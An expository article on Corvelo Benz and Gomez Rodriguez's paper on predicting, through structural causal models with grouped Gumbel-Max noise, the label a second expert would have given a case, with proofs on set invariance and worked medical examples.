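# Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions: Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez on predicting what another expert would have said

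## The problem of predicting an unasked expert's opinion

Counterfactual inference of second opinions means predicting, from the label one expert gave a case, the label another expert would have given it. Suppose a doctor examines a patient after a blow to the head and grades the concussion as severe. The hospital's records contain the patient's age, symptoms, test scores and other details, along with the grades that this doctor and her colleagues gave earlier patients. A decision support system has to estimate how a particular colleague, who never saw this patient, would have graded the concussion.

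In *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions*, Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez posed the problem in this form, using concussion as their example. They published it in the proceedings of the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), held in Eindhoven in the first week of August. Both worked at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany, and Corvelo Benz also belonged to ETH Zurich. Gomez Rodriguez studies software that helps people make decisions instead of replacing them. In CORDIS's *AI just needs a little of that human touch*, a European Commission article about that research, he compares his group's models to "an additional head".

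Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez start from the fact that experts are scarce. They cite medical studies in which second opinions helped establish diagnoses or reduced unnecessary procedures, but no hospital can collect several opinions on every patient. A system that inferred the missing opinions could help decide when a second opinion is worth seeking. Cases that a colleague would probably grade differently from the first doctor should take priority over those she would almost certainly grade the same. The system could also help decide whom to ask, by identifying the colleague most likely to disagree with the first doctor.

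Other researchers had already built systems that flag cases on which experts tend to disagree, but those systems do not use one doctor's conclusion to infer what a named colleague would conclude. *Doubting AI Predictions*, by De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski, comes closer to the question of whom to ask. It proposes helping people assess an algorithm's recommendation by identifying experts likely to offer a complementary opinion. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez instead infer one human expert's opinion from another's. Their goal is to predict the grade the colleague would have given, whether or not either expert is right.

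### What the first label reveals

Two patients can have identical recorded features and still differ in ways that a doctor in the room would notice. This is why Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez specify that the question concerns the *same* instance (their word for one particular case), not another instance with the same features.

Knowing one doctor's opinion of a patient can change the prediction of another's considerably. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of the patients with a certain record look dazed during the examination, and nobody writes this down. Doctor A grades every dazed patient as severe and everyone else with that record as mild. Doctor B grades 80% of the dazed patients as severe, and 10% of the others. From the record alone, the chance that B would say "severe" is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%. If A has graded this patient as severe, the patient must have looked dazed,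 so the chance rises to 80%. If A had said "mild", the chance would be 10%. For a different patient with the same record, it stays at 31%, whatever A said about the first one.

So A's grade contains information that the record lacks. The obvious way to use it is ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns from past examples how to predict an output from inputs. The program would take A's grade as an input, along with age and symptoms, and learn to predict B's grade.

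Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reject this approach because it would take too much data. To learn how B's grades relate to A's, the program needs a sizeable number of patients whom both doctors have graded, and as many again for every other pair of doctors. The paper's experiment on real data involves 114 experts (people who labelled images online), who form 6,441 pairs. Those experts gave 20,426 labels to 1,560 images, about 13 per image. Spread evenly, that would leave each pair with roughly 19 images in common, which is not much data for learning how two people's choices among ten possible labels depend on each other and on the image. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez picked this dataset for its unusually large overlap between experts, whereas in a hospital where second opinions are rare, many pairs of doctors would have no patients in common.

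Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez instead split the learning into two steps. The first trains a separate model for each expert on that expert's own labels. The experts don't need to have labelled the same cases for this step, so 114 experts give 114 fairly ordinary learning problems. The second step uses a small amount of jointly labelled data to work out which experts resemble one another.

This argument is strong against a supervised model that treats each pair of experts as a separate problem, but weaker against one that pools data across pairs. A pooled model could use what it learned from experts A and B to improve its predictions about A and C, so it would need less data on each pair. Pooling still requires some assumption about how experts resemble one another, and a causal model is one way to make that assumption explicit.

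### Observing, intervening, and asking what would have happened

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez state their problem as a structural causal model, a set of equations that each compute one variable from its direct causes and a noise term, which represents whatever the model does not record. All of the randomness comes from the noise, so fixing the noise values determines every other variable.

Tsirtsis, Gerstenberg and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines*, a tutorial for the UAI conference, give a small example. Patients are at risk of going blind, and a robot decides by the equivalent of a coin flip whether to treat them. Let $T = 1$ if a patient receives the treatment and $B = 1$ if the patient goes blind. The equations are

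$$T = U_T, \qquad B = T \cdot U_B + (1 - T)(1 - U_B).$$

Here $U_T$ is the coin flip, and $U_B$ equals 1 for the 1% of patients who have a rare condition. The treatment blinds these patients, and going without it is harmless to them. The other 99% go blind unless they are treated, and the treatment saves their sight.

If we only watch the robot at work, half of the patients go blind. Suppose a doctor breaks the robot so that it treats everyone. This is an intervention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines as overriding the normal equation for one variable while leaving the other equations unchanged. We replace $T = U_T$ with $T = 1$, usually abbreviated $do(T = 1)$, and the probability of blindness drops to 1%.

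A counterfactual question starts from something that has already happened. A patient received the treatment and went blind; would this patient have gone blind without it? Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, sets out a procedure with three steps:

1. Infer the noise from what happened. Only a patient with the rare condition goes blind after treatment, so $U_B = 1$.
2. Change the choice. Replace the equation for the treatment with $T = 0$.
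3. Recompute the outcome with the inferred noise. The second equation now gives $B = 0$, so the patient would have kept their sight.

If we withhold the treatment from a new patient about whom we know nothing, the probability of blindness is 99%. But for the patient who went blind after treatment, the probability that they would have gone blind without it is zero. The two calculations use the same equations and the same intervention, and differ only in what we know about the noise. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) describes interventional distributions as forward-looking and counterfactual ones as retrospective. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez later adapted its model.

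A well-known weakness of retrospective answers is that experiments generally cannot check them. Pearl points out that an experiment cannot show what fraction of the treated patients who recovered would not have recovered without treatment, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. Second opinions are an exception, but this depends on the experts not talking to each other.

### The formulation

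In the second-opinion problem, the choice that changes is whom to ask. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez write

$$Y = f(X, Z, U),$$

where $X$ is the instance's features, $Z$ is the set of experts asked, and $U$ is the noise, meaning all the unrecorded influences on the labels. The output $Y$ contains one label from each expert in $Z$, chosen from a fixed list of $k$ possible labels. Two more equations generate $X$ and $Z$ from noise terms of their own, and all three noise terms are independent of one another.

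The hospital observes a patient with features $x$, asks only expert $h$ (so $Z = \{h\}$), and receives the label $c$. To find out what expert $h'$ would have said, the system goes through Pearl's steps. It updates the distribution of $U$, giving more weight to those values of the noise under which $h$ would have answered $c$. Then it sets $Z = \{h'\}$. Finally it recomputes $f$ for the same $x$ and the updated noise. In the authors' notation, the result is the counterfactual distribution

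$$P^{\mathcal{M} \,\mid\, X = x,\; Z = \{h\},\; Y = c \,;\; do[Z = \{h'\}]}(Y).$$

The $\mathcal{M}$ is the causal model. What follows the vertical bar is what in fact happened, and what follows the semicolon is the change.

The dazed patient fits this scheme. The patient's dazed look is part of $U$, and we can infer it from A's grade of "severe". If we then replace A with B and recompute, the chance of "severe" is 80%. The answer is a probability because $U$ also contains whatever leads B to grade one dazed patient in five as mild, and A's grade gives no information about that.

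The formulation defines the quantity to be estimated but doesn't specify the function $f$ or how the noise behaves. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez use their grouped version of the Gumbel-Max model for both. The formulation also comes with two assumptions.

One assumption is that experts do not communicate. Each forms an opinion alone, as when several doctors see a patient separately, so asking B as well as A cannot change what A says. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call this set invariance. The assumption fails if the doctors discuss the patient in a meeting. It also fails if B reads A's notes before the examination, at least if we want to predict the opinion B will give after reading them. The authors accept that only some applications satisfy the assumption, and they leave relaxing it to future work.

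The other assumption is that the assignment of experts to instances does not depend on the instance. Suppose instead that a clinic sends its most worrying patients to a senior doctor. Her past grades would then come from an unusually ill group, and a model trained on them would overstate how often she would say "severe" about an ordinary patient with the same record. The clinic's choice of doctor would also be evidence about the patient. These problems arise mainly when the clinic sorts patients by things the record omits, since the model already takes the recorded features into account. In their experiment with image labels, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez presume that the assignment was random. This condition would be harder to meet in a hospital that refers patients to doctors according to their needs.

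The experts' labels can still be statistically dependent under both assumptions. Doctors A and B in the example never talk to each other, yet A's grade moves the forecast of B's from 31% to 80% because both doctors react to the same dazed look. The look is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a latent common cause, meaning that it influences both grades but is missing from the recorded variables. A's grade helps us a good deal in predicting B's when we know only the record, but it would add nothing if we also knew whether the patient looked dazed.

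Many methods for combining expert labels make the stronger assumption that experts are independent. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025), for instance, presents an algorithm that consults doctors one at a time and estimates the true label from their answers, weighting each doctor by estimated accuracy. Because it assumes independence, the algorithm can't account for a hidden feature that misleads two doctors in the same way. Inferring a second opinion from the first depends on that kind of shared influence. If each doctor's noise were independent, the first doctor's grade would add nothing to what the record already reveals about the second's, and the system could do no better than predict each doctor from the features alone.

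## What the proofs establish about checking a counterfactual against data

Suppose experts A and B label images "yes" or "no", and each says "yes" half the time. A has said "yes" to an image that B never saw. If A and B have never labelled the same image, we cannot tell from their records what B would have said, because very different models fit those records equally well. In each model below, a fair coin flip for each image decides A's answer.

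| How B answers | B's overall share of "yes" | Chance that B says "yes" when A does |
|---|---|---|
| Follows A's coin, so they always agree | 50% | 100% |
| Follows A's coin in reverse, so they always disagree | 50% | 0% |
| Follows a separate coin | 50% | 50% |

Values in between are possible too. Let $q$ be the share of images to which both experts would say "yes". It can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and the chance that B says "yes" when A does is $q/0.5$. We can learn the 0.5 from the separate records, but not where $q$ lies in that range, even if each expert labels a million more images.

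In *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, Shpitser and Pearl (2012) call a quantity identified if every model that fits the data gives the same value for it. Two models that fit the data but give different values for a quantity prove that it is not identified, and the table has three such models.

Having more possible outcomes doesn't make the problem easier. In an example from Oberst and Sontag, one action leads to outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, and another leads to them with probabilities of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Suppose someone took the first action and got outcome 2. For each action, we can divide the line from 0 to 1 into one interval per outcome, each as wide as the outcome's probability, and use the same random number to select an interval for both actions. The other action would certainly have led to outcome 3 if the intervals run in the order 1,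 2, 3, 4, but to outcome 4 if they run in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. Both orders reproduce the probabilities for both actions, so no experiment on the two actions can provide evidence for one order over the other.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that the same difficulty seems to apply to second opinions. Earlier researchers dealt with it by making an untestable assumption about the causal mechanism. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* proves that experts who work alone are a special case, in which one can answer the counterfactual question from data.

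### Set invariance

The proofs rest on the assumption of set invariance, which has an exact mathematical form. Recall that $f(x, \zeta, u)$ is the list of labels that the experts in a set $\zeta$ give to an instance with features $x$ and noise $u$. The function is set invariant if, whenever $\zeta$ is part of a larger set $\zeta'$,

$$f(x, \zeta, u) = \big(f(x, \zeta', u)\big)_{\zeta} \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } u.$$

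The subscript on the right means that we keep only the labels from the experts in $\zeta$. In words, suppose we hold fixed every influence on one patient's grades, recorded or not. If the hospital then adds doctors to the list, those already on it give the same grades as before.

The equation has to hold for every value of the noise, not just on average. For example, a doctor might grade 30% of patients as severe whether or not a colleague is involved, but choose different patients in each case. The model would then not be set invariant, although the doctor's overall figures would not show it.

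### From separate experts to a testable counterfactual

Theorem 2 gives a simple way to build a set-invariant model. Each expert $h$ has a separate function $f_h(x, u)$, which depends on the features $x$ and the noise $u$ but not on who else is asked. The model predicts the labels from a set of experts by computing each expert's function. Removing some experts from the set doesn't change the labels of the others, which is all that set invariance requires.

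Theorem 3 states the converse, that every set-invariant model is equivalent to one of this kind. The proof defines each expert's separate function as the label that expert gives when asked alone, $f'_h(x, u) = f(x, \{h\}, u)$. Since $\{h\}$ is a subset of every set $\zeta$ that contains $h$, set invariance implies that $h$ gives the same label alone as in $\zeta$. The rewritten model therefore produces the same labels as the original for every patient, set of experts and noise value.

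Any link between two experts' labels must therefore come from the features and the noise they have in common. This also justifies modelling each expert separately and working out the dependence between experts afterwards. But the common noise can have many components, and two experts may respond to the same ones, to different ones, or to the same one in opposite ways. All three models in the table are set invariant, so we can't tell from that assumption alone which of them is right.

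Theorem 3 doesn't provide a test for set invariance either. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez note that if a model's equations don't already separate the experts, it may be hard to tell whether some equivalent model does.

Theorem 4 moves from single labels to probabilities. For any set $\zeta$ inside a larger set $\zeta'$,

$$P^{\mathcal{M};\,do[Z=\zeta]}(Y = y \mid X) = P^{\mathcal{M};\,do[Z=\zeta']}\big((Y)_{\zeta} = y \mid X\big).$$

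Each side is the sum of the probabilities of all the noise values that lead the experts in $\zeta$ to give the labels $y$. Set invariance guarantees that the same noise values qualify on both sides, and their probabilities are also the same because choosing whom to ask does not alter the noise. Corollary 1 applies this to a single expert, so A's chance of saying "severe" about a patient with a given record is the same whether the hospital asks A alone or with ten colleagues.

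The result that matters most is Corollary 2. Imagine that a hospital asks both doctors about a patient, reads A's grade and leaves B's in a sealed envelope. Predicting what is in the envelope is a matter of ordinary conditional probability. Now imagine that the hospital asked only A, and wants to know what B would have said. This is a counterfactual question, but if the doctors do not communicate, it has the same answer. Formally, let $P_{\text{cf}}$ be the counterfactual distribution defined earlier, for an instance with features $x$ that only $h$ labelled, as $c$. Then for any label $c'$ and any set $\zeta$ that contains both $h$ and $h'$,

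$$P_{\text{cf}}(Y_{h'}=c') = P^{\mathcal{M};\,do[Z=\zeta]}(Y_{h'}=c' \mid Y_h=c,\,X=x).$$

For the proof, write the counterfactual probability that $h'$ would have given the label $c'$ as a sum over noise values:

$$\sum_u P\big(u \mid x,\, f(x,\{h\},u)=c\big)\cdot \mathbb{1}\big[f(x,\{h'\},u)=c'\big].$$

The first factor is the probability of the noise given that $h$, asked alone, said $c$. The second is 1 if $h'$, asked alone, would say $c'$ under that noise, and 0 otherwise. By set invariance, we can replace both solo labels with the labels the two experts give when the hospital asks everyone in $\zeta$. The sum is then the probability that $h'$ says $c'$ given that $h$ says $c$, when both label the instance.

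This settles the example of the two experts who each say "yes" half the time. Both experts label the same images without conferring, and we count how often B says "yes" to the images that A labelled "yes". Whether B does so for all of them, none of them or about half tells us which row of the table is right. If A says "yes" to 100 images and B agrees on 70, then the estimated chance that B would say "yes" to an image that A labelled "yes" and B has not seen is 70%, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

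Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) call that margin statistical uncertainty in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*. They attribute it to limited data and distinguish it from causal uncertainty, which arises when several causal models fit the same probabilities. Joint labels remove the causal uncertainty about B's answer, and labelling more images reduces the statistical uncertainty.

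Checking the counterfactual also doesn't require knowing what the noise consists of. In the concussion example, the hospital could have both doctors grade a sample of patients with identical records. It would find that B grades as severe about 80% of the patients whom A grades as severe, even if nobody realised that the doctors were reacting to a dazed look.

### How far the result reaches

All of this depends on set invariance, which data can refute but not confirm. A researcher could test Corollary 1 by assigning some images at random to A alone and others to both A and B. If A says "yes" noticeably more often in one group than in the other, set invariance is false. Theorem 4 allows a similar test of whether A and B agree equally often with and without a third expert.

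A model can pass such tests and still be wrong. Suppose B would always give the same answer as A when alone, but always contradicts A when they answer together. If A says "yes" half the time, B does too in both settings. Corollary 1 holds for both experts, yet their joint labels would always lead us to predict the opposite of what B would have said alone.

The best evidence for set invariance is therefore how the labels were produced. A hospital can have each doctor submit a grade before seeing anyone else's. This may not be enough, because a doctor who knows a colleague will also examine the patient might take less care. Adding a colleague would then change the doctor's grade even though the two exchanged no opinions.

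Corollary 2 also complicates the paper's case against supervised learning. Its right-hand side is the quantity a supervised learner would estimate if it took A's label as an input and predicted B's. With enough instances labelled by both experts in every pair, such a learner could infer second opinions without a causal model. A causal model needs less data only because it adds assumptions about how experts resemble one another, and the identification result doesn't show that those assumptions are true.

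Some such assumption is unavoidable for two experts who have never labelled the same instance, even if each has labelled some of the same instances as a third expert. Suppose that A, B and C each say "yes" half the time, that A and B agree on half of their shared images, and that B and C agree on half of theirs. A and C might still always agree, or always disagree.

Which instances the experts label jointly also matters. If a hospital assigns doctors at random, it can treat their grades as experimental data. But hospitals tend to seek second opinions on difficult cases. Suppose that 80% of patients with a certain record are clear cases, on which two doctors always agree, and that the doctors agree on half of the rest. They would agree on 90% of these patients overall. If the hospital asks both doctors only about the unclear cases, the recorded agreement will be 50%, and a system trained on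 those grades would predict far too much disagreement about ordinary patients.

### Why treatment outcomes are harder

A hospital can ask both doctors about the same patient, but it can't both give the patient a drug and withhold it at the same time. A doctor could withhold the drug this month and give it the next, but the patient may have changed by then.

Researchers can estimate some counterfactuals directly by physical experiment, and Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, ask which ones. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, give the example of how people who would naturally follow one diet would fare on another. But no randomised experiment can measure how often a treatment is both necessary and sufficient for an outcome, because this depends on two outcomes for the same person under incompatible treatments.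 A second opinion looks like that kind of quantity, since it links what A says when asked alone to what B says when asked alone, but set invariance makes it possible to observe both labels at once.

Bodik (2026), in *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome*, examines what researchers have to assume when they lack this option. One example is a drug that lowers blood pressure. Unmeasured traits, such as a genetic predisposition, affect a patient's blood pressure with or without the drug, so the observed outcome is a clue to the missing one. Bodik measures the strength of the link by $\rho$, the correlation between the two outcomes among patients with the same recorded features. If the outcomes vary equally with and without the drug, the prediction for an untreated patient with outcome $y$ is

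$$\hat{\mu}_1 + \rho\,(y - \hat{\mu}_0),$$

where $\hat{\mu}_1$ and $\hat{\mu}_0$ are the estimated average outcomes of similar patients with and without the drug.

Suppose these averages are 130 and 140, and one untreated patient has a reading of 160. The patient's predicted reading on the drug is 130 if $\rho = 0$, 140 if $\rho = 0.5$, and 150 if $\rho = 1$. A clinical trial can establish the two averages but not $\rho$, because each patient contributes only one of the two outcomes. Bodik proves that populations with different values of $\rho$ can produce identical data but require different predictions.

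Many existing methods implicitly set a value for $\rho$. Predicting from the patient's features alone amounts to setting $\rho = 0$, and adding the drug's average effect to the patient's own reading amounts to setting $\rho = 1$. In Bodik's simulations, where the true value was known, a badly wrong choice of $\rho$ caused errors that larger samples did not remove. Even with the right correlation, researchers must also assume the full shape of the dependence. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) separates this choice, which it describes as arbitrary and unfalsifiable, from the effects of interventions, which researchers can typically test.

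Bodik remarks that if both outcomes were available for some individuals, the problem would reduce to ordinary regression with the observed outcome as an extra input. Joint labels provide both outcomes when the experts work alone.

Researchers who would rather not choose a value can calculate the range of answers that fit the data. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, do so for models of step-by-step decisions, in which each action leads to the next state with a known probability. Let $a$ be the probability of what in fact happened, and $b$ the ordinary probability of some outcome under a different action. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of that outcome lies between

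$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{a+b-1}{a}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \min\left(1,\ \frac{b}{a}\right).$$

The same arithmetic applies to two experts, A and B, with no joint labels. If each says "yes" half the time, B's chance of agreeing with a "yes" from A could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If A says "yes" 90% of the time and B 80%, that chance lies between 78% and 89%, which might be precise enough for some purposes.

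Lally and colleagues narrow their ranges with two assumptions. Counterfactual stability limits when an outcome may switch to another. Under counterfactual monotonicity, observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual case, and an outcome that was possible but did not occur cannot become more likely. The average width of the ranges fell modestly, from 0.646 to 0.552, in a navigation task with unreliable moves, and only from 0.140 to 0.138 in a simulation of sepsis treatment.

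Plausible assumptions can also contradict each other. In a small example from the same paper, an outcome has an ordinary probability of 60%, but its counterfactual probability could be anything from 0 to 100%. The Gumbel-Max model, which satisfies stability, puts it at 65%. Adding the monotonicity assumption rules out 65% and leaves exactly 60%. No amount of data on how the system behaves under each action could decide between the two figures. If the same disagreement arose over a second opinion, a researcher could settle it by having both experts label more of the same instances and counting the results.

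## How the model groups similar experts and infers a label

Inferring one expert's opinion from another's requires knowing how much noise the two experts share. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that experts share all of their noise with others in their group and none with experts outside it. They determine which experts can be grouped together using counterfactual stability, a condition that Oberst and Sontag devised for treatments and their outcomes.

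### When two experts count as similar

Oberst and Sontag wanted to exclude counterfactuals that make little sense. In their example with four outcomes, one ordering of the intervals implied a switch from outcome 2 to outcome 3, even though changing the action made outcome 3 less likely and outcome 2 no less likely. Counterfactual stability rules this out by allowing an observed outcome to change to another only if changing the action multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's.

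With second opinions, the change is from asking expert $h$ to asking expert $h'$. Let $p(c)$ be the probability that $h$ gives the label $c$ to an instance with features $x$, and let $q(c)$ be the same probability for $h'$. If $h$ has said $c$, counterfactual stability requires that, for every other label $c'$,

$$\frac{q(c)}{p(c)} \ge \frac{q(c')}{p(c')} \quad \text{implies} \quad P_{\text{cf}}(Y_{h'} = c') = 0.$$

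Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call two experts similar if they meet this condition. They give the example of two doctors choosing between surgery, radiation and chemotherapy for a patient with a tumour. Doctor $h$ chooses surgery, and doctor $h'$ is generally more likely than $h$ to choose surgery and less likely to choose either therapy. If the doctors are similar, $h'$ would also have chosen surgery for this patient. If they are not similar, they may weigh some hidden fact about the patient differently.

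"Similar" has an unusual meaning here, because two doctors who operate at very different rates can be similar as long as they disagree only in the permitted direction. If two doctors have identical probabilities for every label, all the ratios equal 1 and the condition rules out any switch, so they are similar only if they agree about every patient.

Counterfactual stability concerns what $h'$ would have said, so in general no data can test it. Conditional stability keeps the same inequality but applies to instances that both experts label. Its conclusion is that

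$$P(Y_{h'} = c' \mid Y_h = c,\, X = x) = 0,$$

which means that the two experts never give this pair of labels to the same instance.

Theorem 7 proves that the two conditions are equivalent if experts work alone. By Corollary 1, each expert's probabilities are the same whoever else the hospital asks, so the inequality holds in both settings or in neither. By Corollary 2, the counterfactual probability that $h'$ says $c'$ equals the conditional probability, so if either is zero, both are. A single image can therefore show that two experts are not similar, if $h$ labels it $c$ and $h'$ labels it $c'$ when the inequality rules out that combination.

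### How shared noise links two labels

In the grouped Gumbel-Max model, expert $h$ belongs to a group $\psi(h)$ and chooses the label

$$f_h(x, U) = \underset{c}{\arg\max}\,\big\{\log P(Y_h = c \mid X = x) + U_{\psi(h),\,c}\big\}.$$

The model adds a random number to the logarithm of each label's probability, and the expert gives the label with the largest sum. For each instance, experts in the same group share one random number per label. These numbers are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, which we can generate by computing $-\log(-\log u)$ for a uniformly random $u$ between 0 and 1.

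Because of a property of this distribution known as the Gumbel-max trick, the expert chooses each label with exactly the probability used in the formula. Sorting experts into groups therefore affects only how their labels are correlated, not how often each expert gives each label.

Suppose that, for patients with a certain record, doctor $h$ chooses surgery, radiation and chemotherapy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For doctor $h'$, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. The doctors are in the same group, and $h$ has chosen radiation for one of these patients. To simulate what $h'$ would have chosen, the system takes three steps:

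1. Draw sums that make radiation win for $h$. The winning sum comes from a standard Gumbel distribution. The sums for surgery and chemotherapy come from Gumbel distributions shifted by the logarithms of 0.5 and 0.2, and cut off so that neither can exceed the winning sum.
2. Subtract the logarithms of $h$'s probabilities from the sums, which leaves the noise.
3. Add the logarithms of the probabilities for $h'$ to the same noise, and pick the label with the largest sum.

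One draw might look like this:

| Label | Sum for $h$ | Noise | Sum for $h'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 0.7 | 1.4 | **0.9** |
| Radiation | **0.8** | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Chemotherapy | −0.5 | 1.1 | −0.8 |

On this draw, $h'$ chooses surgery. The system repeats the steps many times (1,000 in the experiment with image labels) and estimates each label's probability as the share of draws that produce it. Oberst and Sontag also mention a simpler method, which is to draw the noise freely and discard every draw on which $h$ would not have chosen radiation. Here that would reject 70% of the draws, and more if $h$ had given a rarer label.

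For two experts, we can also calculate the answer exactly. Both choose the label $c$ if its sum is the largest for each of them. That requires, for every other label $j$,

$$U_c \ge U_j + \log \max\left(\frac{p_j}{p_c},\ \frac{q_j}{q_c}\right).$$

This is another contest between sums with Gumbel noise, so the Gumbel-max trick gives the probability that $c$ wins it:

$$P(\text{both choose } c) = \frac{1}{\sum_j \max\left(p_j/p_c,\ q_j/q_c\right)}.$$

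For radiation, the three terms of the sum are 2.4, 1 and 0.67, so the doctors both choose it for 24.6% of these patients. Since $h$ chooses radiation for 30%, the chance that $h'$ agrees is 0.246/0.3, or about 82%. The same calculation for the other labels, together with the overall rates for $h'$, fills in the rest:

| What $h$ chose | Surgery from $h'$ | Radiation from $h'$ | Chemotherapy from $h'$ |
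|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Radiation | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Chemotherapy | 23% | 2% | 75% |
| Any label, if the doctors are in different groups | 60% | 25% | 15% |

The zeros follow from stability. Expert $h$ can prefer radiation to chemotherapy only if the noise for chemotherapy minus the noise for radiation is at most $\log(0.3/0.2)$, or 0.41. Expert $h'$ can prefer chemotherapy to radiation only if that difference is at least $\log(0.25/0.15)$, or 0.51. No noise values satisfy both conditions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez use this argument to prove that all experts in a group are similar to one another.

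Sharing noise is a strong assumption. It implies that these two doctors agree on 89.6% of such patients, just under the 90% maximum possible given their overall rates. If they were in different groups, they would agree on 40.5%.

### Sorting the experts into groups

The system first estimates each expert's probabilities from that expert's own labels. It then checks the instances that several experts labelled. It puts two experts in separate groups if it finds even one violation of conditional stability between them. They may share a group if they have labelled at least one instance in common and it finds no violation.

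This usually leaves many possible groupings, because similarity does not carry over from pair to pair. Expert A can be compatible with B, and B with C, while A and C violate the condition. To choose among the groupings, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez draw a graph in which each expert is a point and a line joins each compatible pair. Each line has a weight, which measures how much sharing noise changes the error in predicting the two experts' labels from each other. A negative weight means that sharing reduces the error. (The paper's notation for the baseline is confusing, but the calculation only works if the baseline gives every expert separate noise.)

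The task is then to divide the experts into cliques, groups in which a line joins every pair, so that the total weight inside the groups is as low as possible. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently, so Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez use a randomised greedy algorithm. It starts a group with a random expert and keeps adding the compatible expert with the lowest total weight to the current members, as long as that total is not positive. When it can add nobody else, it starts a new group from the remaining experts.

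The grouping can depend on which expert the algorithm starts with. Suppose the line between A and B has a weight of −3, the line between B and C has a weight of −4, and no line joins A and C. If the algorithm starts with A, it groups A with B and leaves C alone, for a total of −3. If it starts with B or C, it groups B with C and leaves A alone, for a better total of −4. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore ran the algorithm ten times on the image labels and kept the grouping with the lowest total.

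Under this procedure, two experts who never labelled the same instance can't share a group. This is stricter than the model requires. If expert A shares all of B's noise and B shares all of C's, then A must share all of C's too, so joint labels from A and B and from B and C could in principle be enough to group A with C. In a hospital where few patients see two doctors, most pairs of doctors couldn't be grouped, and the system would often have to ignore the first opinion and predict the second from the patient's record alone.

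Errors in the estimated probabilities can make the system record false violations and miss real ones. Suppose it estimates the probabilities for $h'$ as 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2 instead of the true 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. If $h$ chooses radiation for a patient and $h'$ chooses surgery, the system will record a violation, although the true probabilities permit this disagreement. If $h$ chooses surgery and $h'$ chooses radiation, the system will miss a real violation. Because one violation permanently separates a pair, a single click on the wrong label could also separate them. The risk is higher for experts with many images in common.

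Even with perfect estimates, the model cannot represent experts who share only some of their noise. The doctors who reacted to a dazed look are an example. B grades slightly more patients as severe than A does (31% against 30%), so stability requires B to say "severe" about every patient whom A grades as severe, but B does so for only 80% of them. With enough joint labels, the system would find a violation and separate the two doctors. It would then ignore A's grade when predicting B's, even though A's grade is very informative.

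### Whether Gumbel noise is justified

Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, criticize stability even as a general principle, arguing that it needs support from knowledge of the particular field. In their example, patients have a bad, better or best outcome with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% without treatment, and 20%, 20% and 60% with it. Suppose an untreated patient had the "better" outcome, and doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse. This patient could not have had a bad outcome with treatment. Stability still allows it, because treatment lowers the probability of "better" but leaves that of "bad" unchanged. The Gumbel-Max model would put the chance of a bad outcome at about 6%.

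The objection applies to second opinions whenever the labels have an order, as grades of concussion do. In that case, the three outcomes become "mild", "moderate" and "severe", and two doctors replace the two treatment options. The second doctor might be so cautious that she never gives a lower grade than the first. If the first doctor says "moderate", the Gumbel-Max model would still leave a 6% chance that the second says "mild".

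Haugh and Singal also show that the Gumbel-Max model is not the only one that satisfies stability, a question Oberst and Sontag had left open. They modelled a patient who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly stopped paying for mammograms, and asked how likely she would have been to survive with regular screening. In one scenario, the range of answers that fit the model's probabilities was up to about 10 percentage points wide. Assuming stability narrowed it to about 5 points, but it would have narrowed to a single number if only one model satisfied stability. Using the medical assumption that better care never makes a patient worse, instead of stability, narrowed the range to about 1 point.

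The choice between stable models also matters in the surgery example. Given the two doctors' overall rates, stability alone implies that when $h$ chooses radiation, the chance that $h'$ does too is between 67% and 83%. The 82% figure comes from the Gumbel noise.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, defend Gumbel noise with an argument from the theory of choice. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each option has a fixed value to a person, plus a random fluctuation, and that the person picks the option with the highest total. Suppose the fluctuations are independent and follow the same distribution, and the fixed values are the logarithms of the choice probabilities, up to a constant. A theorem from 1977 then implies that, with more than two options, the fluctuations must follow a Gumbel distribution. Ravfogel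 and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on Thurstone largely because of precedent, and that other models could also satisfy stability.

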